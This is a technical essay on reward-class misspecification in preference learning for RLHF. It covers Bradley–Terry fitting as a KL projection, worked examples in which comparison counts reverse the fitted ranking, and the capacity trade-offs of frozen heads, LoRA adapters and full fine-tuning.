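# The cost of a reward class that is too narrow in learning from preferences

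## Preference data, reward classes and the two sources of error

Preference learning infers what people value from their choices between alternatives. Its best-known use today is in training language models, where it is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After many such comparisons, a program fits a reward function, which gives each pair of prompt and response a number that is higher for responses people tend to pick. Developers then train the model to produce responses with a high fitted reward.

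Developers ask for comparisons because annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to give one an absolute score (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*). Comparisons are still expensive. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, used about 30,000 instances of human feedback, a tiny amount compared with the internet-scale text that trained its base model (Wu and Sun, 2023, *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*).

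That scarcity is a reason to restrict the search. A fitting program searches only a reward class, the set of reward functions it may choose from, such as all weighted sums of a fixed list of features or everything a neural network of a certain shape can compute. A smaller class needs fewer comparisons. But the true reward, the one that governs people's choices, may lie outside the class, and then no number of comparisons will make the fitted reward match it. In theoretical work, realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true reward, and misspecification is the failure of that assumption. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which the learner fits a linear function but the true reward depends on interactions between features that no linear function can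 represent.

### What a comparison measures

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses a and b it sets

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Other functions can replace σ. The Thurstone model uses the normal cumulative distribution function, and *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows any increasing link between reward difference and win probability.

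The standard fitting method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the r in the class that maximizes the sum of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the comparisons. When the candidates are weighted sums of known features, this sum is concave in the weights, so, as Wu and Sun point out, a computer can find the maximum in polynomial time.

The formula depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give the example of rewards [2, 3, 1] and [1, 2, 0] for three responses, which produce the same choices and so cannot be distinguished by any dataset. Adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves the choices unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot settle whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a mediocre answer to another. Latham and Moharrami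 (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, point out that a rule requiring some group's average reward to exceed a fixed threshold has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point of the scale, whereas a rule requiring improvement over a baseline policy is unaffected by such shifts. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, fix the zero point by convention, making the rewards for each prompt sum to zero.

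This freedom also slightly weakens the realizability requirement. As *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) observes, a class can reproduce the true preferences without containing the true reward, provided it contains a reward that differs from the true one by a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a class counts as realizable here.

### From the fitted reward to a policy

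After fitting the reward, the second stage of RLHF changes the policy π, which gives the probability of each response to a given prompt. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. Gopalan and colleagues describe this stage as maximizing the average fitted reward of the policy's responses minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. A larger KL coefficient β penalizes the same divergence more heavily. If the policy can take any form, the optimal π(a | x) is proportional to π_ref(a | x) · exp(r(x, a)/β). Adding a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized, but an error in the reward difference between two responses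 changes their relative probability. With β = 0.5, a response that the fitted reward overrates by 1 relative to a rival ends up e² ≈ 7.4 times too likely relative to that rival.

### How the size of a class enters

The size of a finite class is the number N of candidates. Most classes of interest are infinite, so a covering number replaces N. This is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a chosen distance of one of them, at every prompt and response. For example, a reward might have the form θ·φ(x, a), with one weight θ between −1 and 1 and one feature φ in the same range. For a distance of 0.1, ten functions are enough, those with θ = ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5, ±0.7 and ±0.9. With d weights, and features whose absolute values sum to at most 1, using the same grid for every weight gives 10^d functions. This number grows exponentially with d, but the amount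 of data needed depends on its logarithm, which is only 2.3·d.

A bracketing number serves the same purpose but counts pairs of functions, one lower and one upper, that enclose the predicted win probabilities. If there is only one pair of responses to compare and their reward difference lies between −1 and 1, the win probability lies between 0.269 and 0.731. Zhan and colleagues measure a bracket's width by adding the gaps for both outcomes, "a wins" and "b wins", so a bracket of width 0.1 covers 0.05 of win probability, and ten brackets cover the whole range. They note that bracketing and covering numbers are of the same order here because a comparison has only two outcomes. For a linear reward with d weights, they find that log N is of order d·log(BR/s), where B bounds the size of the weight vector, R bounds the features and s is the resolution.

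Why the logarithm? The argument is short enough to give. Suppose a finite class contains the true reward, and consider a wrong candidate whose win probabilities lie at squared Hellinger distance h² from the true ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. (For two distributions, this distance adds up the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities.)

- The chance that this candidate reaches a higher likelihood than the true reward on n independent comparisons is at most (1 − h²/2)^n, which is no more than e^(−nh²/2).
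- There are fewer than N wrong candidates, so the chance that any of those at distance h or more beats the true reward is at most N·e^(−nh²/2).
- That chance drops to a chosen failure probability δ once h² = 2·log(N/δ)/n.

With probability 1 − δ, the candidate with the highest likelihood has a squared error of at most 2·log(N/δ)/n. Multiplying the number of candidates, N, by a thousand adds only about 7 to log N.

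Zhan and colleagues extend this to the final policy. Under realizability, the policy their method returns falls short of a target policy by at most a constant times K·κ·√(log(N/δ)/n), where K measures how well the comparisons inform the learner about the target policy's responses. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The factor κ is one over the smallest slope of the link function. For Bradley–Terry with reward differences between −H and H, Wu and Sun give it as 2 + e^H + e^(−H), which is 5.1 for H = 1 and 150 for H = 5. Because the required n grows with κ², the wider range multiplies the bound on comparisons by nearly 900. The bound grows this fast because σ flattens at large reward differences, so a response that wins 99% of the time and one that wins 99.9% of the time produce nearly identical data. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time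 Alignment* (2026) describes the same exponential growth as a known weakness of Bradley–Terry fitting.

### When the true reward is not among the candidates

That argument relied on realizability. Because the class contained the true reward, the selected reward had to score at least as well as the true one. If the class does not contain the true reward, the selected reward only has to score at least as well as the other members, all of which are wrong.

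The most common measure of how wrong a reward class is uses the worst-case error. The misspecification level ε is the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the class member for which that largest error is smallest. Adding the same constant to the rewards of every response to a prompt does not count as an error. Suppose the true rewards for three responses to a single prompt are [2, 3, 1] and the closest member of the class assigns [0, 1, −0.6]. Adding 1.8 to the assigned rewards gives [1.8, 2.8, 1.2], which differs from the true rewards by 0.2 on each response, so ε is 0.2.

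*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a paper about learning by imitation, proves an error bound for maximum likelihood in an appendix. The bound holds for probability models in general, so it applies to comparisons. With probability 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger error is at most 6·log(2N/δ)/n plus 2·log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the true distribution and the nearest member of the class. The second term is zero if the class contains the true distribution, and otherwise it does not depend on n.

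Under Bradley–Terry with bounded rewards, it is easy to convert into ε. A reward within ε of the truth misjudges any difference between two responses by at most 2ε. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so the win probabilities are off by at most ε/2, and χ² is then at most κε²/4. Going back from probabilities to reward differences costs another factor κ². With all such constants dropped, this leaves

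squared error ≈ ε² + (log N)/n.

The first term is the approximation error and the second is the estimation error. For a class of ten billion candidates, log N is about 23. If ε = 0.1, the two terms are equal at 2,300 comparisons, at 0.01 each. Ten times the data reduces the total from 0.02 to 0.011, and another tenfold increase, to 230,000 comparisons, reduces it only to 0.0101. After that, only a different class will help much, and a class with a smaller ε will usually have a larger log N. Luo and colleagues prove a version of this split for neural reward models trained on comparisons. Their simulations showed the effects of both errors, with regret first falling and then rising as the networks grew.

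Bounds of the same form hold for other kinds of data and other estimators. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) obtains ε² + (log N)/n, up to constants, for least-squares regression on numerical labels when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) analyses an estimator, different from maximum likelihood, whose squared Hellinger error is at most 68 times the squared Hellinger distance of the nearest class member, plus a multiple of (log N)/n. This bound is cleaner than the maximum-likelihood bound because the same distance appears on both sides. The chi-squared divergence in the maximum-likelihood bound can be far larger than the Hellinger distance when a class member gives almost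 no probability to something that does happen. Bounded rewards rule this out for Bradley–Terry, but the bound then includes the factor κ.

With unlimited comparisons, maximum likelihood converges to the best-fitting reward, which statisticians call "pseudo-true". This is the member of the class whose win probabilities match the data best on average over the pairs people compared, and it may differ from the member that defines ε. The bound limits how far off the best-fitting reward can be on those pairs, but does not apply to pairs nobody compared.

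### Where the error sits

A single number for misspecification doesn't show where the errors are. Instead of using the worst-case error, one can average the error under some distribution, as theorists have done for contextual bandits, problems in which a learner sees a context, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) averages over the sequence of contexts the learner meets. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) also uses an average error to bound regret, the reward lost against a benchmark policy, summed over rounds. Averages are smaller than maxima, so more classes qualify as nearly correct and the bounds are tighter.

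In RLHF, though, the second stage changes which responses occur. Suppose the closest reward in a class is exact on 99% of the data and wrong by 1 on the remaining 1%. Its average squared error is 0.01, the same as that of a reward wrong by 0.1 everywhere. If training then moves the policy onto that 1%, the squared error there is 1. Amortila and colleagues therefore choose the worst-case definition, which guarantees that at least one member of the class stays accurate whatever responses the new policy produces.

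The worst-case measure can be too strict in another way, because it counts an error on a terrible response as much as an equal error on the best one. In *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) limit the error at each response to ρ times the gap between its reward and the best reward, with ρ below 1, so no error is permitted at the best response. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. A worst-case limit of 0.1 permits the fit 0.9, 1, 0, which puts the wrong response first. A gap-adjusted limit with ρ = 0.5 permits the fit 1, 0.95, 0.5. This second fit has a larger worst-case error (0.25 against 0.1, after the most favourable shift), but it keeps the best response first, as every gap-adjusted approximation must.

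Liu and colleagues, who work with numerical rewards, recall that under worst-case misspecification a loss proportional to ε·T over T rounds is unavoidable. Under gap-adjusted misspecification, with ρ small enough, they prove regret of order √T. At ε = 0.1 and T = 10,000, again ignoring constants, that is 1,000 against 100. They write of the assumption that both definitions relax, "Realizability is never true in practice!" Their own condition is hard to check, since it requires some member of the class to be exactly right at a best response nobody has identified yet. It also guarantees only that a good member exists, not that maximum likelihood on comparisons will pick it.

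A rich feature map does not remove the problem either. Latham and Moharrami assume that the true reward is linear in known features, which may come from a frozen neural encoder. They warn that successfully fitting a linear layer on top of such an encoder does not show that the assumption holds.

### Preferences that no reward explains

So far we have assumed that some reward function generates the choices and asked whether the class contains it, but there may be no such function. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as a, b, c, another third as b, c, a, and the rest as c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each two times out of three. No reward can match these majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses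 the same reward and predicts a probability of 1/2 for every comparison, no matter how much the reward class is enlarged.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) separates the assumption that Bradley–Terry holds for some reward from the assumption that the reward class contains that reward. It also notes that methods able to handle cyclic preferences in effect give up on reward modeling. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* goes further and doubts whether, when comparisons are the only evidence, any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering it induces. The cost of a narrow reward class concerns the second assumption, that the class contains the reward, and can arise even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. Some remedies bear on both assumptions. For instance, Wu and colleagues drop the reward and model each pair's win probability directly, which allows cycles. Their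 guarantee still requires realizability, because it assumes that the model class contains the true win probabilities.

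## Three responses and one parameter: what Bradley–Terry fitting returns when the class is too small

A little algebra shows which reward in the class fits best, and an example with three responses shows how much that reward depends on which pairs people compared.

### Maximum likelihood as a projection

Take a single pair of responses. Suppose the first one wins with true probability p, and a candidate reward predicts q. Over many comparisons of this pair, the candidate's average log-likelihood is

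p·log q + (1 − p)·log(1 − q) = −H(p) − KL(p‖q).

Here H(p) is the entropy of the true choice, −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p), and KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence, p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The divergence is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. If p is 0.731, a candidate that predicts 0.731 scores −0.582 per comparison and one that predicts 0.5 scores −0.693. The difference of 0.111 is KL(0.731‖0.5).

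The entropy is the same for every candidate, so it plays no part in choosing between them. If people compare responses i and j n_ij times, the candidate with the highest likelihood is therefore the one that minimizes

Σ n_ij · KL(p_ij‖q_ij),

with the sum running over all pairs. Statisticians call this a KL projection of the true preferences onto the class. The weights in it are the comparison counts.

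The general theory is much older than RLHF. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied how maximum likelihood behaves when the true distribution lies outside the fitted family. White credits Berk and Huber with first studying, independently, whether the estimate converges. In 1967, Huber gave general conditions under which it does. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive the limit from the law of large numbers. The average log-likelihood approaches its expectation, and the parameter that maximizes this expectation gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the true one. The notes assume that this minimum is unique. White warns that the limit may not be the quantity the statistician wanted.

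Gopalan and colleagues prove the preference version as their Proposition 1. They state it for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but their proof is the algebra above and works for any reward class. They assume that the true preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) drop that assumption in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They start from the distribution of winners and losers in the data, whatever produced it, and derive the same projection with the same weights, so the formula also covers cyclic preferences.

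### One number for three responses

In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, one prompt has three responses with true rewards (1, 2, 0), so response 2 is best and response 3 is worst. The reward class contains every vector of the form (α, −α, 0). A reward model would have this class if its reward were a learned weight α times a single feature, equal to 1 for response 1, −1 for response 2 and 0 for response 3.

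The class ranks the responses 2, 3, 1 if α is negative and 1, 3, 2 if α is positive. It cannot produce the true order, 2, 1, 3, and at best puts response 2 first. By the worst-case measure, the closest member has α = −0.5, which gives a misspecification level ε of 0.75.

Each pair of responses, taken alone, implies a different value of α:

| Pair | True reward difference | True win probability of the first | Difference in the class | α that fits this pair exactly |
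|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | −1 | 0.269 | 2α | −0.5 |
| 1 against 3 | 1 | 0.731 | α | 1 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | 0.881 | −α | −2 |

The fitted α is a compromise somewhere between −2 and 1, and the counts determine where. Setting the derivative of the expected log-likelihood to zero gives

2·n₁₂·(0.269 − σ(2α)) + n₁₃·(0.731 − σ(α)) − n₂₃·(0.881 − σ(−α)) = 0.

Each term is the product of a count, the gap between the true and predicted win probabilities, and the rate at which the fitted reward difference changes with α. For pair 1–2 that rate is 2, because the fitted difference is 2α.

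With equal counts the equation reduces to σ(α) + σ(2α) = 0.694, which gives α ≈ −0.43 and fitted rewards of (−0.43, 0.43, 0). The fit correctly ranks response 2 first, but two of its three predictions are poor. It gives response 1 a 40% chance of beating response 3, when people prefer response 1 73% of the time, and it gives response 2 a 60% chance of beating response 3, when the true figure is 88%. Only its prediction that response 1 beats response 2 30% of the time is close to the true figure, 27%.

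Now suppose people compare only responses 1 and 3. Then α = 1, the fitted rewards are (1, −1, 0), and response 2, the best of the three, ranks last. Its reward of −1 comes entirely from the class, which requires response 2's reward to be the negative of response 1's.

This fit also matches its own data perfectly. It predicts exactly the right probability, 0.731, that response 1 beats response 3, so held-out comparisons of the same kind would not reveal a problem. With equal counts, the misfit would be visible because the fit predicts the wrong winner for pair 1–3.

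### Where the order flips

At α = 0 the class predicts 0.5 for every pair, and the left side of the equation becomes

−0.462·n₁₂ + 0.231·n₁₃ − 0.381·n₂₃.

The expected log-likelihood is concave in α, so its maximum lies above zero exactly when this expression is positive. That happens when n₁₃ is greater than 2·n₁₂ + 1.65·n₂₃. If the other two pairs have equal counts, responses 1 and 2 change places once people compare 1 with 3 about 3.65 times as often as they compare each other pair, or in about 65% of all comparisons. Solving the equation for other ratios gives:

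| Comparisons of 1–3 for each comparison of 1–2 and of 2–3 | Fitted α | Fitted order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.43 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3.65 | 0 | all tied |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1, 3, 2 |
| only 1–3 compared | 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

In all of these rows, the people comparing responses follow Bradley–Terry exactly, comparisons are unlimited, and the optimizer finds the true maximum. Gopalan and colleagues stress this because earlier accounts had blamed similar failures on scarce data or on the path taken by gradient descent. In their example, changing which responses are compared with each other is enough to reverse the result.

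The reversal carries over to the policy. Suppose the reference policy chooses each of the three responses a third of the time, so the average true reward is 1. With a KL coefficient β of 1, training on the true reward would raise that average to 1.58. Training on the equal-count fit raises it to 1.17, while training on the fit from pair 1–3 alone lowers it to 0.85.

Such lopsided counts can arise in RLHF because the responses usually come from the reference policy, so a pair appears in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities. Suppose the reference policy produces response 2 with some small probability and splits the rest equally between the other two. The order flips once response 2's share falls below about 12%. This matters because much of the point of RLHF is to find good responses that the current model rarely writes. Gopalan and colleagues assume a uniform reference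 policy and fix the counts separately. Drawing both responses at random from that policy would compare all pairs equally often, so their reversal requires someone to choose pairs unevenly, which is unnecessary when the reference policy is skewed.

### The same counts when the class contains the truth

The class of all vectors (α, 2α, 0) also has one parameter, but it contains the true reward, at α = 1. Each of the three pairs implies α = 1, so any mixture of counts gives the same answer.

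The counts still affect precision. A thousand comparisons of responses 1 and 3 determine α with a standard error of 0.071, while a thousand comparisons of 2 and 3 give 0.049, because the reward difference in that pair changes twice as fast with α. As is usual in statistics, an unbalanced design wastes some data, and more data makes up for it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting recovers the true preferences on the compared pairs whenever the class can represent them. The number of comparisons needed then depends on the margin between the responses in each pair and on how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another. Connection matters most in a rich class. If all three rewards were free, comparing only 1 with 3 would leave the reward of response 2 undetermined, however many comparisons were made. A learner with that class would at least have no grounds for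 ranking response 2, whereas the learner with the class (α, −α, 0) ranks it last.

Under misspecification, the estimate still becomes more precise as data accumulate, but around the wrong value. The Stanford notes give its variance by what statisticians call the sandwich formula, which is the variance of the gradient from one observation divided by n times the square of the average curvature. For the class (α, −α, 0), with 10,000 comparisons spread at random over the three pairs, the standard error is 0.015. The fitted α will therefore almost certainly lie between −0.47 and −0.38, and a second dataset would agree with the first if it were collected in the same way, but not if the pair frequencies were different. One practical check is to refit the reward with the pairs reweighted and see whether the ranking changes. This requires some comparisons of every relevant pair, so it would fail in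 the worst case above, where people compare only 1 and 3.

### A least-squares version

The equation for α has no closed-form solution, but it has a good approximation. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that when all the win probabilities are close to one half, Bradley–Terry fitting is nearly the same as least squares on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), again weighted by the comparison frequencies. This is because the KL divergence between two such probabilities is about one eighth of the squared difference in their log-odds.

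Xing proves this for a class in which every item has its own free score, but the same approximation works for the one-parameter class. The log-odds are just the reward differences, so α should minimize

n₁₂·(2α + 1)² + n₁₃·(α − 1)² + n₂₃·(α + 2)²,

which gives α = (n₁₃ − 2·n₁₂ − 2·n₂₃) / (4·n₁₂ + n₁₃ + n₂₃). For equal counts this is −0.5, against the exact −0.43, and the order flips at a ratio of 4 instead of 3.65. The approximation gives pair 2–3 slightly too much influence because it ignores the flattening of σ at large reward differences.

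The one-eighth rule also seems to hold on real votes. Xing took 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two language models, and fitted one score per model. The rule predicted that the best scores would lose 0.0038 bits per vote compared with the observed win rates. The actual loss was 0.0034 bits, even though some log-odds were as large as 1.8, well outside the range the theorem covers.

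Xing's main concern is a different source of misspecification. People notice some differences between responses more easily than others, so a large difference in value can produce a nearly even vote. In Xing's example, items A, B and C have true values 2, 1 and 0. People barely notice A's advantage over B or C (log-odds of 0.4 in both cases, say) but clearly see that B is better than C (log-odds of 2). The majority prefers the better item in every pair, but with equal counts the fitted scores put B above A. A larger reward class would not help, because each item already has a free score. The ranking again depends on the counts, and A ranks first under the least-squares formula once people compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

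Fixing the weights in advance removes this dependence. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines its target as an unweighted least-squares fit to the log-odds of all pairs, which exists whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. For the class (α, −α, 0), the same approach gives α = −0.5 regardless of how often each pair is compared, though the result is still wrong about responses 1 and 3. It also requires a usable estimate of the win probability for every pair, including pairs people rarely compare. That is feasible for ranking a few dozen language models but much harder for free-form responses, where most pairs never occur twice.

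### Less scatter around the same target

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes variance-reduced preference optimization, a method for misspecified reward models. Does the method move the best-fitting reward closer to the true reward, or does it only reduce the variance of the estimate around the best-fitting one?

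The method first trains an auxiliary model of preferences. This can be larger than the reward model, and it need not assume a reward at all. Training of the reward model then uses a loss with three parts:

- the usual loss on the human comparisons
- minus the loss that the auxiliary model would expect on those same pairs
- plus the loss that the auxiliary model would expect on fresh pairs drawn from the reference policy

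If the reference policy generated the data, the second and third parts are equal on average and cancel, so the minimizer of the expected loss is unchanged. In any one dataset, though, the two parts differ by chance. If pair 1–3 appears more often than expected, the correction offsets most of the effect, provided the auxiliary model is accurate.

The theorems of Ye and colleagues confirm that the method only reduces scatter. They split the expected suboptimality gap of the final policy into the gap that remains at the best-fitting reward, a variance term and a smaller remainder. Their method shrinks only the variance term, and the first part is the same as for the ordinary method. If the class contains the true reward, even this gain disappears in large samples, because the best-fitting reward then matches every pair and it no longer matters which pairs the sample contains.

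In the three-response example, with each pair equally likely and a perfect auxiliary model, the variance of the fitted α falls by 15%, lowering the standard error at 10,000 comparisons from 0.0149 to 0.0137. The estimate still centers on −0.43. If the pair frequencies favored 1–3 by ten to one, the method would converge to 0.40, as ordinary maximum likelihood does, and would slightly more consistently rank the best response last. Changing the value it converges to requires changing either the weights, such as by reweighting the comparisons toward the responses of a new policy, or the class, as in AuxDPO, the remedy Gopalan and colleagues propose for direct preference optimization.

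Ye and colleagues report larger gains in practice. On a dataset of dialogues from Anthropic, GPT-4o-mini preferred their model's responses to those of a model trained with direct preference optimization about 80% of the time. Variance reduction may explain some of that gain, since real datasets are small relative to the models. But their method also did better in a simulation where the reward assumption held, although their theory predicts no difference there in large samples. They suspect that direct preference optimization estimated the preferences badly in that simulation. The win rates are good evidence that their method trains better models from the same comparisons, but they don't show how much of the original error came from the reward class.

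## Frozen features, low-rank adapters and growing networks: what a smaller class saves and loses

A neural reward model usually consists of a backbone and a head. The backbone is a pretrained language model without its output layer. It turns a prompt and a response into a vector of a few thousand numbers, called features, and the head computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which trains both parts on the comparisons. A developer who wants a smaller reward class can freeze the backbone and train only the head, allow only limited changes to the backbone, or start with a small network and enlarge it as comparisons accumulate.

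Freezing the backbone also saves compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating only the reward model's head while the policy trains, because updating the whole model would take too much compute. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the backbone has already learned general features from enormous amounts of text, while the head depends entirely on preference data. Training only the head assumes that some weighted sum of the pretrained features comes close to the true reward.

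### Counting parameters

The usual way to make limited changes to the backbone is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Most of a language model's parameters are in large weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product BA of two much smaller matrices. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, then B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W. A head on 4,096 features has only 4,096 weights.

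These counts give an upper limit on log N, the capacity term in the error bounds, but that limit can be far too high. It comes from the grid argument that gave log N = 2.3·d for d weights, which works for any class with bounded parameters in which a small change to a parameter makes a small change to the reward. For example, if a head's weight vector has length at most 10 and its features all lie within 0.01 of a 50-dimensional subspace, ignoring everything outside the subspace changes no reward by more than 0.1. At that resolution, the head has about 50 parameters that matter rather than 4,096. Fine-tuning has a similar effect because it starts from pretrained weights and usually stops after one or two passes through the data, so it reaches only a small part of the class.

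The number of parameters can also understate a reward class's capacity. Luo and colleagues prove a bound for deep reward networks in which the capacity term is roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers, because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones.

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that the error in the fitted parameters shrinks like √(d/n) for smooth reward models with d parameters. They object that earlier bounds restrict the complexity of the class, which can leave the true reward outside it. Their own theorem still assumes that the class contains the true reward, and it requires the comparisons to carry information about every direction in parameter space. Each comparison gives information about only one direction, so the full matrix above would need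 at least 16.8 million comparisons to meet this requirement. A LoRA adapter can never meet it if both B and A are free, because doubling B and halving A changes the parameters without changing any reward.

### Where a larger class overtakes a smaller one

The trade-off is easiest to see if we take the counts at face value and set

error = floor + parameters / n,

where the floor is the squared approximation error. The floors here are invented for illustration: 0.02 for the head, 0.005 for the adapter and 0 for the full matrix.

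| Comparisons (n) | Head | Rank-8 adapter | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.061 | 0.66 | 168 |
| 1 million | 0.024 | 0.071 | 16.8 |
| 4.1 million | 0.021 | 0.021 | 4.1 |
| 100 million | 0.020 | 0.0057 | 0.17 |
| 3.3 billion | 0.020 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 billion | 0.020 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |

The adapter does better than the head beyond about 4.1 million comparisons, and the full matrix does better than the adapter beyond about 3.3 billion. Each crossover equals the number of extra parameters divided by the reduction in the floor, which is 61,440 / 0.015 for the head and the adapter. If the adapter lowered the floor by half as much, it would need twice as many comparisons to match the head.

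Developers train adapters and whole backbones on tens of thousands of comparisons and get useful reward models, which the table, taken literally, would rule out. The effective capacity must therefore be far smaller than the parameter count. If log N were a thousandth of the parameter count in every case, the crossovers would fall to about 4,100 and 3.3 million comparisons. Predicting the crossover reliably would require good estimates of both the effective capacity and the floor, and theory only partly helps in estimating the floor.

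### What an adapter can represent

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, study when a low-rank adapter can make a frozen network compute the same function as a target network. They do not study whether training would find such an adapter.

Zeng and Lee's simplest case is a single linear layer. The adapter has to make a change E, the target matrix minus the frozen one. The singular values of E, in decreasing order, measure the size of this change along its main directions. The best rank-R adapter cancels the R largest singular values, and the worst-case error that remains equals the next largest. Zeng and Lee extend this classical theorem to a stack of L linear layers with a rank-R adapter on each. They find that the ranks add up, so the remaining error is the (RL + 1)th singular value.

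The size of that error depends on how fast the singular values fall. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a rank-8 adapter on one layer leaves an error of 1/9, or 0.11, and rank-8 adapters on 32 layers leave 1/257, or 0.004. If they are all 1, the worst-case error stays at 1 in both cases. LoRA therefore relies on the assumption that moving from the pretrained model to the true reward mostly requires changes in a few directions.

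Zeng and Lee prove that adapters can make a frozen, nonlinear, fully connected network reproduce any smaller target network exactly if their rank is at least the width times the target's depth divided by the frozen network's depth. For a width of 4,096, a frozen network of 32 layers and a target of 2 layers, that rank is 256. The adapters then have 67 million parameters in total, twice as many as the target. For transformers, a rank of half the embedding size is sufficient, and each adapter then has as many parameters as the matrix it modifies. A lower rank is enough only if the frozen model is already close to the target.

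Below the sufficient rank, Zeng and Lee bound the error for fully connected networks but not for transformers, and their transformers lack the skip connections used in practice. Their theorems may also require more than a reward model needs, because the adapted network has to match every output of the target, while a reward is a single number. In a linear network with a head on top, a rank-one change is enough to represent any linear reward. These results therefore don't give the minimum error of a rank-8 adapter in an actual reward model.

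Zeng and Lee also prove that if the first layer of a network has random weights and stays frozen, then almost surely no choice of weights in the later layers reproduces even a one-layer target exactly. A frozen layer can cause this kind of failure by discarding information, since if it gives two responses the same features, nothing built on top can give them different rewards. Pretrained layers are far from random, so the result does not rule out heads on frozen backbones, but it does mean that the lowest error such heads can reach depends on the quality of the features. Adapters also depend on that quality. In small experiments with networks of width 16, Zeng and Lee found that the error fell to nearly zero at rank 8, as their theory predicts, and that pretraining the network on the target distribution lowered the rank needed.

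### A slower rate for non-convex classes

The formula floor + parameters / n also assumes that a learner's excess loss, meaning its expected loss above that of the best member of its class, shrinks like 1/n. When the class does not contain the true reward, this rate is guaranteed if the class is convex, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. If the class is not convex, the excess loss may shrink only like 1/√n.

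For example, a class might contain only two candidates, one predicting that response a beats response b 40% of the time and the other predicting 60%. If the true figure is 50.5%, the second candidate is slightly better. After 10,000 comparisons the observed share has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so there is a 16% chance that it falls below 50% and maximum likelihood picks the worse candidate. The average excess loss is about 0.00064. With a million comparisons, the chance of picking the worse candidate is the same if the true figure is 50.05%, and the average excess loss is 0.000064. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the loss in the hardest case only tenfold. If the class instead contained every prediction between 40% and 60%, the average excess loss after n comparisons would be about 0.5/n, or 0.00005 at 10,000, and a hundred times as much data would reduce it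 a hundredfold.

The interval in this example contains the true value, but the fast rate also holds for convex classes that don't contain it. Log-loss curves upward as a function of the reward difference, so if two members made very different predictions and were equally good, their average would be better than either. A convex class contains that average, so near-ties can occur only between members that predict almost the same thing, and choosing the wrong one does little harm.

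Among the classes in the table, only the head is convex. Low-rank adapters are not, because the average of two rank-8 matrices can have rank 16. If the eighth and ninth singular values of the required change are equal, a rank-8 adapter can fit either of those two components but not both, so two different adapters tie for best. When every weight is free, the network's set of reward functions is still generally non-convex because its layers are nonlinear.

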